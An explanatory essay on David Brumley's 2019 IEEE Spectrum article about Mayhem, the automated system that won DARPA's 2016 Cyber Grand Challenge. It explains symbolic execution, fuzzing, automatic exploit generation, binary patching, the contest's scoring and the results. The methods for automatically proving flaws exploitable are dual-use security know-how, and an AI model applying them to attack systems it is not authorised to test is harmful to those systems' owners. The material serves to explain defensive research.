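# David Brumley's 2019 IEEE Spectrum essay on Mayhem, a machine that finds and patches software flaws

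## What did Brumley's essay say, and to whom?

In January 2019 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published "Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them", an essay by David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Cyware (2019), a security news service, listed it on 29 January. Mayhem is a computer system that searches other programs for security flaws, proves that the flaws are real and repairs them. In August 2016 it won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for machines working without human help that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas. Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, built Mayhem and by 2019 was selling a service based on it.

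*IEEE Spectrum* is the general magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. Its readers design radios, chips and power grids. They are comfortable with technical material, but most of them do not work in security. The magazine had already covered the contest in a report by Amy Nordrum, which appears in the press list in ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC*. Brumley added the winner's own account and a view of where the technology would go.

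A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner does not want. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of 64 characters and then copies in whatever arrives. A longer name spills over into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may get the computer to run the attacker's commands. That overlong name is an exploit, which is an input or program that uses a vulnerability and so proves that it is real. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability or blocks its use. In this example, a check on the length of the name would do. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, or an attack that uses one, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare a patch.

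Most commercial software reaches its users as a binary, the machine code that a computer runs, without the source code that people wrote. Mayhem began as a research tool for binaries. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, including Brumley, described it in 2012. Because such a tool doesn't need source code, people can use it without the software maker's cooperation. Before the 2016 final, Brumley complained that only a program's developer could check its security. "We want to free that ability for everyone," he said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*.

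The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes Brumley as a founding member of and academic adviser to a world-ranked hacking team, which Foundry's *David Brumley* names as PPP. The team competes in capture the flag contests, in which teams attack each other's software and defend their own. Brumley and two other Carnegie Mellon alumni founded ForAllSecure in 2012, according to the university.

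### The argument, in Brumley's order

Brumley starts with the investor Marc Andreessen's 2011 remark that software is eating the world. In the opening, which the Indonesian university BINUS reprinted, he moves from medical devices and self-driving cars to internet-connected lightbulbs and thermometers, and concludes that everyone is more exposed to attack than ever. As evidence, he says that programmers add 111 billion lines of code a year and that zero-day break-ins in the United States will average one a day by 2021. He and his colleagues spent "nearly 10 years" on technology to make software safe automatically, and founded a company to sell it. He writes that they still lacked proof that the technology worked as they claimed, and that a prize competition gave them the chance to provide it.

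At this point the scene shifts to a hotel ballroom in Las Vegas in 2016, where the team sits biting its nails, fairly sure that it has just lost. Brumley leaves the team there while he explains what the contest was for. DARPA feared that the country might one day lack the people or the tools to fend off attacks. On one side stand the black hats, skilled hackers who break into systems for their own gain and whose tools also end up with amateurs, the "script kiddies". His example is the botnets of 2016, armies of hijacked cameras and video recorders that flooded parts of the internet with traffic. On the other side stand the white hats, who use the same skills to stop such attacks, and there are too few of them to protect commercial software, let alone infrastructure and weapons. He gives the contest's outline too: some 100 teams at the start, seven in the final, $2 million for the winner.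 (He dates DARPA's announcement to 2014; it came in 2013.)

Brumley explains Mayhem in terms an engineer can grasp quickly. Polycount's *Mayhem is a machine that can automatically detect, exploit, and patch cybersecurity vulnerabilities* quotes a passage in which he uses the equation x + 5 = 7 to compare the machine's two ways of finding flaws. Symbolic execution solves the equation, while fuzzing tries random values until it hits 2. The example gives little idea of how hard the equations become in a real program.

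One result may have changed in the retelling. Polycount reports that Mayhem found 14,000 unique vulnerabilities in Debian, a free operating system, and that 250 of them were completely new. AlphaAtlas gives the same numbers in *Engineers Automate Software Exploitation and Patching*, a post on a computer hardware forum. But Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, had reported 13,875 new bugs, of which 250 allowed an attacker to open a shell, a prompt for giving the machine commands. In that version nearly all the bugs were new, and only 250 came with proof that an attacker could exploit them. The 2018 article, written for specialists, is safer to rely on, since a bug that crashes a program is often of no use to an attacker.

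The essay's title describes a machine that patches the flaws it finds, but its last paragraphs, which AlphaAtlas copied out, are more cautious. In 2019, ForAllSecure was selling the first versions of its service to early adopters, including the US government and companies in high technology and aerospace. Brumley writes that the service so far "mostly indicates problems", which human experts then repair. He predicts that systems like Mayhem will work with human experts "for a good while to come". In "the more distant future", he and his colleagues believe, "machine intelligence will handle the job alone". He gives no date for either prediction, so the second can't be proved wrong in any particular year.

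Dan Geer, a security researcher, doubted that second step. In a 2019 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, he wrote that AI might turn out to be very good at finding bugs, but he found it hard to imagine that any substantial organisation would let its AI fix those bugs on its own. Known bugs could then pile up faster than anyone could ship the fixes.

### Benefit, danger and a product for sale

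The dangers in Brumley's opening all come from people: criminals, the amateurs who borrow their tools, and a labour market with too few defenders. He presents automation as the answer, and the line under the essay's title refers to teams that "automated white-hat hacking". But when a machine proves a flaw by writing an exploit, an attacker could use that exploit too. This worry was public before the essay appeared. *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Morris, 2016) reported the digital rights group's warning three days after the 2016 final. Lay readers of the essay's retellings also had concerns. One member of the hardware forum called the idea a nightmare and hoped that black hats and state agencies would not get hold of it. A commenter under Polycount's article wondered whether a false alarm might lead Mayhem to break the software it was protecting.

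Brumley's account of the contest makes a failure look like a sign of strength. Mayhem crashed partway through and its makers despaired, but it won on the lead it had already built. Alex Rebert, another of the company's founders, gave Business Insider much the same account, so there is no reason to think Brumley embellished it. Polycount concluded that without the crash, Mayhem would probably have finished far ahead of its rivals. A buyer thinking of relying on Mayhem to protect a network might be more concerned that it stopped working for more than half of the contest.

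Brumley takes his comparison with the Wright brothers from Mike Walker, the DARPA official who ran the contest. Walker said the first flights did not go far but pointed the way to transcontinental routes. The comparison implies that the machine's limits are those of an early stage. It is persuasive because everyone knows how aviation turned out, but in 2016 nobody knew how autonomous defence would, and plenty of inventions have had a modest early success and gone no further. On the night of the contest, Walker had also made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, calling the result a proof of principle in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

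Brumley was selling the product he described. He is open about this, mentioning the company in the fourth paragraph and its customers at the end. Still, the essay is structured like a pitch, with a growing threat, too few people to meet it, a machine that meets it and a first version already for sale. SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* reports a later $45 million Pentagon contract to extend Mayhem's use on military software. It also reports Brumley's explanation that the tool is meant to assist human experts and make them more productive, not replace them. That matches the first step of his forecast but omits the second. His commercial interest doesn't make his account false, but it is a reason to check the numbers he uses to describe the threat.

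### The 111 billion lines

Brumley states the first number, 111 billion lines, as fact. It dates back at least to December 2016, when it appeared in *Application Security Report 2017* (Mello, 2016), published by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures and sponsored by Code Dx, which sold tools for managing vulnerabilities. Mello attributes the number to an estimate by Secure Decisions, a division of a company that develops security software, but doesn't explain how Secure Decisions arrived at it. Within weeks, Cybersecurity Ventures' founder, Steve Morgan, was using the number without that attribution.

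Geer called the claim "unsubstantiated" and tried to check it. He assumed 20 million developers, each writing 10,000 to 15,000 lines a year, and concluded that they would account for only 20 to 30 percent of the 111 billion lines. His multiplication is off by a factor of ten. Those developers would write 200 to 300 billion lines a year, about two to three times the claimed total, so his rough check, done correctly, gives no reason to think 111 billion is too high. The figure is still a guess of about the right size, with no published working. It also applies to only one year. Cybersecurity Ventures' *The World Will Store 200 Zettabytes Of Data By 2025* (2020) assigns the 111 billion to 2017 and predicts 338 billion for 2025.

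Brumley's conclusion from the number is less reliable than the number itself. He writes that every line "presents a potential new target", but Geer assumed 40 flaws per thousand lines and one vulnerability per hundred flaws, which works out at one vulnerability per 2,500 lines. On those assumptions, 100 billion new lines a year would contain 4 billion flaws and 40 million vulnerabilities. The "billions of vulnerabilities" in Mello's report would then be right for flaws of every kind but about a hundred times too high for vulnerabilities. Forty million is still far more than the world's white hats could deal with by hand, so Brumley's point about the shortage holds.

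### One zero-day a day

The second number is a forecast by Morgan. It appears in *Zero Day Report 2017* (Mello, 2017), another sponsored publication of the same firm, where Morgan predicts that "newly reported zero-day exploits" will rise from one a week in 2015 to one a day by 2021. Brumley presents it as a forecast of break-ins in the United States, which the passage does not mention. Mello's report ends by presenting the Cyber Grand Challenge as the future of defence, so Brumley, who won that contest, was citing a publication that had already advertised it.

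One a day would be 365 in 2021. Several teams count zero-days that attackers have actually used. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) gives the count from Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters. The Hacker News (2022) compared that total with those of earlier years, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) revised it. Henriquez's *Threat actors exploited more zero-day vulnerabilities in 2021* (2022) reported a separate count by the security firm Mandiant. The most recent figures are in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, who are threat researchers at Google.

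| Year | Morgan's forecast | Zero-days found in use | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 52 (his starting point) | 28 | The Hacker News |
| 2020 | | 25 | The Hacker News |
| 2021 | about 365 | 58, later 69 | The Hacker News; Google |
| 2021 | about 365 | 80 | Mandiant, in Henriquez |
| 2022 | | 41 | Google |
| 2023 | | 100 | Charrier and colleagues |
| 2024 | | 78 | Charrier and colleagues |
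| 2025 | | 90 | Charrier and colleagues |

By this measure the forecast was four to six times too high, and even the count for 2023, the record year, was little more than a quarter of the forecast. The forecast's starting point was nearly twice Project Zero's count for 2015. The forecast was right about the direction, as the numbers rose sharply in 2021, but Stone attributed most of that rise to better detection and disclosure, not simply to more attacks.

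The rows do not form a single consistent series. Charrier and colleagues place every year from 2021 to 2025 between 60 and 100, but Google had published a count of 41 for 2022, so the later team must be counting more widely or have learned of more cases since. They count a vulnerability only if someone exploited it maliciously before a patch was publicly available and someone else noticed and reported it, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

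The conclusion is the opposite under a looser definition. Mello's report also uses "zero-day" for flaws that researchers found and reported before any known attack, and for 2016 it lists 135 vulnerabilities in Adobe's products, 76 in Microsoft's and 50 in Apple's. Those three companies alone account for five a week, so by this definition zero-days were appearing at a rate close to one a day when Morgan made the forecast, and probably faster.

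None of these counts can test the version Brumley printed, a daily break-in somewhere in the United States, because attackers can use a single zero-day to break into many networks. In 2025 extortionists using the name CL0P broke into the Oracle business software of numerous organisations, then wrote to their executives demanding money. That whole campaign accounts for one or two of the 90 in the table.

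## How does Mayhem find a flaw, prove it and patch it?

Mayhem starts from a binary, which has none of the names and structure that programmers rely on, so the code must first be translated. Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon wrote a free tool, the Binary Analysis Platform, that turns each instruction into statements in a simpler language, where every effect is explicit. In the account by Cha and colleagues, for example, the instruction that ends a subroutine becomes one statement that loads an address from memory and another that jumps to it. Source code doesn't show that address, yet it is what an attacker most wants to overwrite. The translation has to be right for every instruction, which is tedious work. In *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 article, the group recalls needing almost a year to stop finding mistakes in how it handled one small family of instructions, those that shift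 the bits of a number left or right.

### Solving for an input

A program normally runs on a specific input, such as 3. Symbolic execution leaves the input as an unknown, x, and records what the program does to it as a formula. Wherever a test in the program depends on x, the analysis follows both outcomes and records the condition that leads to each.

Brumley's x + 5 = 7 could come from a program that reads a whole number x, adds 5 and then makes two tests. The first is whether the result is above 100. The second is whether it equals 7, and if it does, the program runs a faulty line. Two tests with two outcomes each give four paths:

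| Above 100? | Equal to 7? | Condition for the path | An input that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x + 5 > 100 and x + 5 = 7 | none |
| yes | no | x + 5 > 100 and x + 5 ≠ 7 | 96 |
| no | yes | x + 5 ≤ 100 and x + 5 = 7 | 2 |
| no | no | x + 5 ≤ 100 and x + 5 ≠ 7 | 0 |

Mayhem passes each condition to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. No value satisfies the first condition, so Mayhem drops that path. For the third, the solver finds the value 2, and anyone can run the original program on 2 and watch it fail. In real software a condition may involve hundreds of bytes of input, but most are still quick to solve. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes an experiment with 5.6 million queries, in which 99.98 percent of the queries the solver solved took a second or less.

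### Too many paths

The number of conditions is a bigger problem than their difficulty. Each new condition can double the number of paths through the program, so 20 independent conditions give 2^20, or 1,048,576, paths, and a loop adds another condition each time it repeats. In *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014) give a seven-line program with 2^100 paths. It counts the letter B in a 100-character input and fails if the count is exactly 75. They ran four symbolic execution tools, including Mayhem, on it for an hour each, and none found the failure.

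Mayhem's 2012 design addressed the more immediate problem of running out of memory. Some earlier tools split into two copies at each test and ran all the copies at once, which was fast until they filled the machine's memory. Others followed one path at a time and restarted the program for each new path, repeating millions of instructions. Cha and colleagues alternated between the two methods and called the result hybrid execution. Mayhem makes copies until it reaches a memory limit, then saves some of the unfinished paths to disk. For each one, it mainly saves the condition for the path so far. To resume a path, it solves that condition for an input, runs the program on that input at normal speed to the same point, and continues from there. In a one-hour test on a Windows program, this was ten times as fast as following one path at a time.

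The same paper deals with memory addresses that depend on the input. Programs often use a character as a position in a table, for instance to look up its lower-case form. If the character is unknown, so is the address, and a 32-bit machine has about four billion possible addresses. Choosing one makes the formula easy to solve but throws away solutions. Mayhem does this when the program writes to memory. When the program reads, Mayhem uses the solver to find the lowest and highest possible addresses and, if the range is small enough, puts only the contents between them into the formula. Without this step, Mayhem failed to produce an exploit for more than 40 percent of the programs in the paper's tests, even after several hours of analysis.

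Path merging, unlike the previous two techniques, reduces the number of paths by writing one formula that covers both outcomes of a test. In the letter-counting program, each character contributes 1 if it is a B and 0 if it isn't, so the analysis only has to check whether a hundred such terms can add up to 75. Avgerinos and colleagues' version, called veritesting, merges paths through simple stretches of code and goes back to following them one at a time at anything hard to express in a formula, such as a request to the operating system. They built a tool called MergePoint on top of Mayhem, and it found the letter-counting failure in 47 seconds.

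Merging shifts work to the solver by giving it harder formulas. The solver's share of the running time rose from 19 to 63 percent, and more of its attempts timed out. Merging still improved results on average. When MergePoint ran for half an hour on each of 1,023 Linux programs, it found 148 bugs with merging and 76 without. But merging reduced how much code it reached in 206 of the programs, and even with merging it reached an average of only 40 percent of the lines.

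### From a crash to a proof

Most crashes are useless to an attacker. To find out whether a crash is exploitable, Mayhem adds a requirement to the condition for the path. The input must also control which instruction the processor runs next and lead it to commands the attacker has chosen. An input that satisfies the whole condition is an exploit. Cha and colleagues tried this on 29 vulnerable programs and got a working exploit for every one, taking from two seconds to nearly four hours. Two of the vulnerabilities were zero-days.

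The researchers helped Mayhem by specifying how long the input should be or how it should begin, and for ten of the programs they supplied an input that already caused a crash. When they reduced this help for six programs, they found that in most of them removing a single character could keep Mayhem from finding the flaw within the time limit.

A working exploit rules out a false alarm, because a developer can run it and see the result. But failing to produce an exploit doesn't show that a bug is unexploitable. For *Automatic Exploit Generation*, the group used simple fuzzing to find 52 distinct bugs in 1,168 Debian programs. Checking by hand, they judged five of the bugs exploitable. Mayhem produced exploits for four of them, each in 28 seconds or less. It failed on the fifth because a single redundant condition overwhelmed the solver. After the researchers deleted that condition, Mayhem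 produced the exploit in less than five seconds.

A program may still be unsafe even if Mayhem finds nothing. The analysis may have run out of time or never reached the flawed code, or the flaw may be of a kind that nobody programmed Mayhem to look for. Brumley's example is the timing attack, in which the time a program takes to respond reveals a secret. Better engineering can reduce the number of missed flaws but can't eliminate them, because Rice's theorem implies that no method can identify every exploitable bug in every program without ever raising a false alarm. An exploit from the 2012 version also doesn't show that an attack would succeed on a well-defended computer, since that version did not try to bypass the protections that operating systems add.

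### The Debian study

The group's largest test covered all of Debian, 37,391 programs by Brumley's count, and yielded the 13,875 new bugs and 250 exploits he reported in 2018. He puts the cost at 28 cents a bug and $21 an exploit. TechSpot, in its article on the essay, wrongly called only 250 of the bugs new, since Brumley describes all 13,875 as "previously undiscovered" in an article for ForAllSecure. But in the same article he also calls the crashes "successful hacking" and the bugs vulnerabilities, which claims much more than the study showed.

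His running times don't agree with each other. He gives three years of computing in total and five minutes a program, but 37,391 programs at five minutes each need only about 130 days. Avgerinos and colleagues published an earlier set of results, with 33,248 programs, 11,687 bugs and 152 confirmed exploits. They allowed each program up to 15 minutes per experiment, and they ran three experiments, though not every program was in all three. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* also gives 15 minutes at a time. Three such rounds over 37,391 programs would take at most 3.2 years, so Brumley's three years is believable and the five minutes is probably a slip. (The 2014 paper has a discrepancy of its own. Its text gives 18 months of computing, but its table of totals gives 235,623,757 seconds, about seven and a half years, which is more than the 15-minute limit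 allows.)

The prices are also less certain than they look. Avgerinos and colleagues used a private cluster of 100 virtual machines and originally estimated that each bug would have cost 28 cents on computers rented from Amazon. The $21 per exploit seems to come from the earlier results, since 11,687 bugs at 28 cents each, divided by 152 exploits, comes to $21.53. The later totals would give $15.54.

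Neither price includes repairs. By the time of the 2014 paper, the group had reported 1,043 crashes to Debian, whose maintainers had fixed 162 bugs and never marked a report as impossible to reproduce. Two years later Koushik Sen, in *Technical Perspective*, put the number of fixes at 229, about 2 percent of the bugs in the paper. The researchers spent most of their own time finding the right developer for each bug and disclosing the dangerous ones responsibly.

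### A cruder method

In February 2015, Michal Zalewski, a security researcher who had written a popular fuzzer, argued in *Symbolic execution in vuln research* that symbolic execution had had little effect on practical bug-finding. He didn't dispute its potential, and he compared fuzzing to banging two rocks together. But speakers at security conferences had been announcing the end of such crude tools for a decade.

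Microsoft's symbolic execution tool, SAGE, was at least one substantial exception. According to Avgerinos and colleagues, it found a third of the bugs discovered through file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7. Sen makes a much bigger claim, that it found a third of all the bugs discovered during development. Still, the people who built Mayhem came to accept part of Zalewski's view. Brumley writes that he and others had valued symbolic execution as a technique "we could publish papers about", and that they learned from the contest not to look for a single best method.

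Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to see which make it crash. ForAllSecure says fuzzing can run hundreds of tests a second, while symbolic execution can take seconds or longer for a single run. But fuzzing is unlikely to find a flaw that only a few inputs trigger. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides, a program fails only if a 32-bit number equals 10. Random guessing would take an average of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) tries to hit that value, or 99 days at 500 tries a second, whereas symbolic execution can find it with one query to a solver.

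For the 2016 contest, ForAllSecure paired its symbolic executor with a fuzzer called Murphy. The two exchanged test cases through a shared database, choosing those that reached new code. The symbolic executor could work out an input that passed a narrow check, and Murphy could then try many variations of that input to test the code beyond it. The inputs Murphy found gave the symbolic executor new starting points. In a blog post that Defense One (2016) quoted, Brumley wrote that the fuzzer "is great at quickly finding shallow bugs, but fails on complex cases", while the symbolic executor reached deep paths but was not always fast enough to explore them all. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar pairing from the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose team also reached the final.

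By Brumley's count, fuzzing found 67 percent of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found 33 percent. This count credits each bug to the method that triggered the final crash. Symbolic execution had often reached a promising part of the code first and passed it to the fuzzer, so 33 percent understates its contribution. Brumley gives no figure for how often this happened, and there may be no fair way to split the credit, since the two methods used each other's results throughout.

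Combining fuzzing with symbolic execution is also the best reply to Zalewski. ForAllSecure reports that the combined method found more than ten bugs in a program that other people had already fuzzed heavily, which suggests that the solver helped it reach code that fuzzing alone had not. But this is only one program, and the company is describing its own technology. The result also leaves much of Zalewski's objection unanswered, since he was criticizing the record of symbolic execution itself.

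### Patching, and deciding not to

Before the contest, the group had never worked on automatic repair. Mayhem patched the binary itself in two ways. The first, hardening, adds general protections and doesn't require knowing where the flaws are. Brumley compares it to fitting seatbelts. One protection, the stack canary, places a known value in front of a subroutine's return address. If the value has changed by the time the subroutine ends, an overlong input has probably overwritten it, and the program stops before it can jump to the wrong place. The flaw remains but is harder to exploit. When Mayhem had found a particular bug, it could instead add a check at that spot, such as a limit on the length of the name in the earlier example.

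Mayhem had to check that its patches didn't break the program, but it had no description of what any program was for, so it used the unpatched program as its standard. As soon as a binary arrived, it began generating regression tests, which are inputs that exercise the program and show how it normally behaves. It then replayed them on every candidate patch to check that the program still worked and to measure how much it had slowed down. These tests can't reveal damage to features they don't exercise. In the ForAllSecure article, Brumley claims only that the team made sure "to the extent we could" that patches lost no functionality.

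By this stage Mayhem usually had several versions of a program to choose from, including the original. The contest took points away for slow or broken programs, so a patch could lose more points than it saved. Brumley puts the threshold at about 5 percent overhead. Above that, leaving the vulnerable program in place could be the better choice, unless someone seemed to be attacking it. Brumley says he saw much the same thing when he was in charge of an organisation's security, where an immediate slowdown mattered more than a break-in that might come "someday". He believes Mayhem won partly because it tested patches and chose among them. The 5 percent threshold suited the contest's scoring, however, and the owner of a hospital's network might accept a much slower program in exchange for a safer one.

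In the part of the essay that BINUS University reprinted, Brumley calls the contest machines "AI systems". Unlike today's systems built on language models, Mayhem relied on program analysis and search rather than deep learning. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. The 2012 version used three of these rules to choose which path to explore next. The highest-priority rule favoured paths on which the input could affect the address of the next instruction.

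The product did not include all of the contest system. According to the ForAllSecure article, potential customers most wanted the parts that found defects, created test suites and checked the quality of patches. The company built those first and left the rest of the prototype for later.

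## What did the Cyber Grand Challenge prove?

In the Debian study, Mayhem found flaws in real software, but people ran it, reported the bugs and waited for Debian's maintainers to fix them. DARPA wanted machines that could do the whole job alone. More than 100 teams entered its contest, and in the qualifying round their machines had 24 hours to analyse and repair 131 programs. The seven finalists ranged from engineers at the defence contractor Raytheon to a two-person team from the University of Idaho.

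DARPA gave each finalist the same hardware, 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), an account by the third-place team. For the final, the machines stood on a stage in Las Vegas with no outside network connection. The only data link was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs, Communications of the ACM reported. The builders watched from a lounge beside the stage and could not intervene.

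DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) set a minimum of 240 seconds for each round and 30 seconds for the break after it. The final ran to 96 rounds, though some accounts give 95 because DARPA numbered the first one 0. In most rounds each machine had 15 programs to protect, and the final used 82 over the day. All were small network services new to the machines, and their authors had built at least one flaw into each.

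Every team had its own copy of each program. A machine scored by attacking its rivals' copies and could replace its own copy with a patched one. DARPA accepted two kinds of exploit. One crashed the program while placing agreed values in the processor's registers, which stood in for taking control of the computer. The other read four bytes from a protected area of memory, which stood in for stealing a secret. When a machine submitted a patch, its copy of the program went out of service for the next round and came back patched in the round after. Meanwhile, the other six machines could download the patched version and look for ways around the patch or copy it.

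### How a good patch could lose points

The organisers explain their scoring in a 2018 article. For each program in each round, according to Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, a machine's score was the product of three numbers, which DARPA multiplied by 100:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. It was the lower of two scores, one for passing tests of the program's normal functions and one for performance. The performance score began to fall when the patched program used over 5 percent more time or memory than the original.
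- Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
- Evaluation was 1 + x/6, where x was the number of rivals whose copies the machine exploited.

A machine that did nothing therefore earned 200 points for a program in a quiet round and 100 in a round when a rival exploited it. Suppose a patch removes a flaw completely but slows the program enough to cut availability to 0.8. (DARPA kept the exact penalty secret before the final, so 0.8 is only an example.) Over the ten rounds after a machine submits the patch, and leaving out any points for attacks, the choices compare like this:

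| Choice | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, no attacks | 10 × 200 | 2,000 |
| No patch, rivals exploit the flaw in five rounds | 5 × 200 + 5 × 100 | 1,500 |
| Sound patch, full speed | 0 + 9 × 200 | 1,800 |
| Sound patch, slow | 0 + 9 × 160 | 1,440 |

The slow patch beats no patch only if rivals would otherwise exploit the flaw in at least six of the ten rounds. The perfect patch needs two such rounds to make up for its one round of downtime. If availability drops below about 0.56, a program with a sound patch scores lower than one that rivals exploit every round.

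Price and colleagues wanted to reproduce the pressure on real organisations, which rarely tolerate downtime, and they took the 5 percent allowance from an industry standard. But in the contest, the victim of a successful attack lost only half of one program's points for about five minutes, far less harm than a real break-in can cause.

### Mayhem's failure and its win

The final scores, with Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, as the source for the counts of exploited programs, were:

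| System | Team | Score | Prize | Programs it exploited | Own programs rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | $2 million | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx (GrammaTech and University of Virginia) | 262,036 | $1 million | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish (University of California, Santa Barbara) | 254,452 | $750,000 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red (Raytheon) | 251,759 | | 6 | 15 |
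| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS (University of Idaho) | 246,437 | | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish exploited more programs than Mayhem and had fewer of its own exploited, yet it finished more than 15,000 points behind. Mayhem also wasn't working for most of the second half. In *The Only Winning Move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) analyzed DARPA's raw data and attributed the failure to Mayhem taking too long to receive data.

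Accounts differ on when this happened. According to fuzyll, Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds, while Team Shellphish dates Mayhem's last captured flag to round 49. The round-by-round scores that fuzyll extracted suggest the trouble began earlier, because from round 38 onwards Mayhem never scored more in a round than an idle machine would have.

By that point Mayhem had 110,327 points, 8,829 more than Xandra. Xandra narrowed the lead by only 823 points in the remaining 58 rounds. Mayhem was idle for most of those rounds but still outscored the other five machines, which were all working.

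A machine could do nothing and still score well because successful attacks were rare. The seven machines together exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, though each program had a flaw its author knew how to exploit. Team Shellphish calculates that an idle machine would have scored 255,678, and fuzyll separately estimates 258,500. Either total would have taken third place and $750,000. Both estimates could be too high, since some machines may have had exploits that failed against every rival's patched programs but would have worked against an idle machine's unpatched ones. Team Shellphish thinks this was uncommon, because Mayhem patched only ten programs.

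Patching so little also helped Mayhem. The builders of Mechanical Phish had guessed that rivals would exploit about 70 percent of the programs, so they had it patch nearly everything. It submitted 107 patches and lost around 17,000 points to downtime. When the team replayed the contest with other strategies, they found that never patching would have earned 267,065 points and second place. Patching a program only after attacking it would have earned 271,506, which was 1,464 more than Mayhem scored. The replay assumes that the rivals would have behaved the same way, and the team points out that any competitor, most obviously ForAllSecure, could make a similar claim.

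The rankings below first place are also uncertain, because DARPA's performance measurements varied between teams even for identical programs that nobody had patched. Team Shellphish calculated that swapping the luck of the luckiest and unluckiest teams could have changed a team's total score by 3.2 percent. That is more than the gap between second and third place, though Mayhem would still have won.

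An idle machine scored well, according to fuzyll, because the task was hard and every system had gaps, not because the game was badly designed. Price and colleagues are more critical of the design, and think that attacking every program with its authors' own exploits, as in the qualifying round, might have given the machines more reason to defend themselves. Both explanations are probably right. The scoring rewarded passivity, but only because the machines missed three-quarters of the programs. Some of those misses came from ordinary programming errors. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs but produced exploits for 15, partly because a stray line of code stopped it from trying any program made of several parts.

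Sharing the patches also achieved less than it might have. Price and colleagues found no case of a machine exploiting a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced. Teams had booby-trapped their patches against analysis, and one trap in Mechanical Phish's patches froze the organisers' display system. Mechanical Phish's builders expected similar traps from other teams, so they did not dare run their heavier analysis on rivals' patches.

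### Slammer, Heartbleed and a mail server

Some of the contest's programs contained rebuilt versions of famous flaws. One was the flaw exploited by SQL Slammer, a worm that infected 75,000 computers in under ten minutes in 2003. Another was Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, which left about half a million secure web servers open to theft. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that six of the seven machines patched the Slammer flaw and six proved it existed. Six also patched Heartbleed, but only one proved it existed. The machines did in minutes what had taken people days or weeks.

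So at least five machines blocked Heartbleed without proving that it was there. They may have found the flaw and failed to build an exploit, but hardening, which works without knowledge of the flaw, could also explain the result. The organisers had hoped to discourage hardening by penalising slow programs. To give very small programs some leeway, they had also padded each one with a useless PDF file and code to read it. Teams removed this padding to offset the overhead of hardening. Mechanical Phish relied on hardening alone in the final, and rivals exploited fewer of its programs than anyone else's.

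The strongest result involved a version of an old flaw in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had published papers on why automatic tools couldn't find the flaw, but DARPA's Mike Walker said that one of the machines found it and proved it was there. The machines also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. They had an advantage, though, because every program they received was certain to be vulnerable. Heartbleed, by contrast, went unnoticed for more than two years in software that people had no special reason to suspect.

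### Against people

The next day Mayhem entered the capture the flag contest at DEF CON, the hacking conference in Las Vegas. Its organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that the winning machine could play against human teams. Walker said in an announcement from DARPA (2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points. PPP, the team Brumley advises, won with 113,555. Mayhem was 1,321 points behind the team in fourteenth place, and Brumley reports that it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. He calls it competitive, but the totals may overstate how well it did. If the scoring gave points for doing nothing, as it had in the all-machine final, a large part of every team's total came from keeping programs running.

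Brumley contrasts what people and machines did well in three pairs:

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | Precision |
| Intuition | Brute force |
| Creativity | Scalability |

Brumley's example of precision is a line of code that PPP suspected but could not work out how to exploit. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could track a program state too complicated for a person to follow. People, however, can sense which part of a program looks tricky and concentrate on it, and they invent new kinds of attack. A machine can search every program in the world for each new kind, but only after someone has programmed it to.

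Shellphish, the only team to qualify for both contests, tried having its human members work with its machine, Mechanical Phish. The machine recorded how they used a program and started its own search from there. This took it deep into programs it could not have explored alone, and it found more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team discovered. The experiment is evidence that people improve a machine's search, but it is weaker evidence that the combination beats skilled people, because the team finished tenth.

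### Seven system calls

Walker's claim that the contest was a proof of principle holds for the cycle as a whole. For most of a day, machines analysed unfamiliar programs, attacked, defended and chose their next moves without human help. All seven machines exploited at least two programs. Nobody had shown this before. Mayhem's breakdown is also part of the result, because a person could perhaps have fixed it during the contest, but the rules didn't let anyone try.

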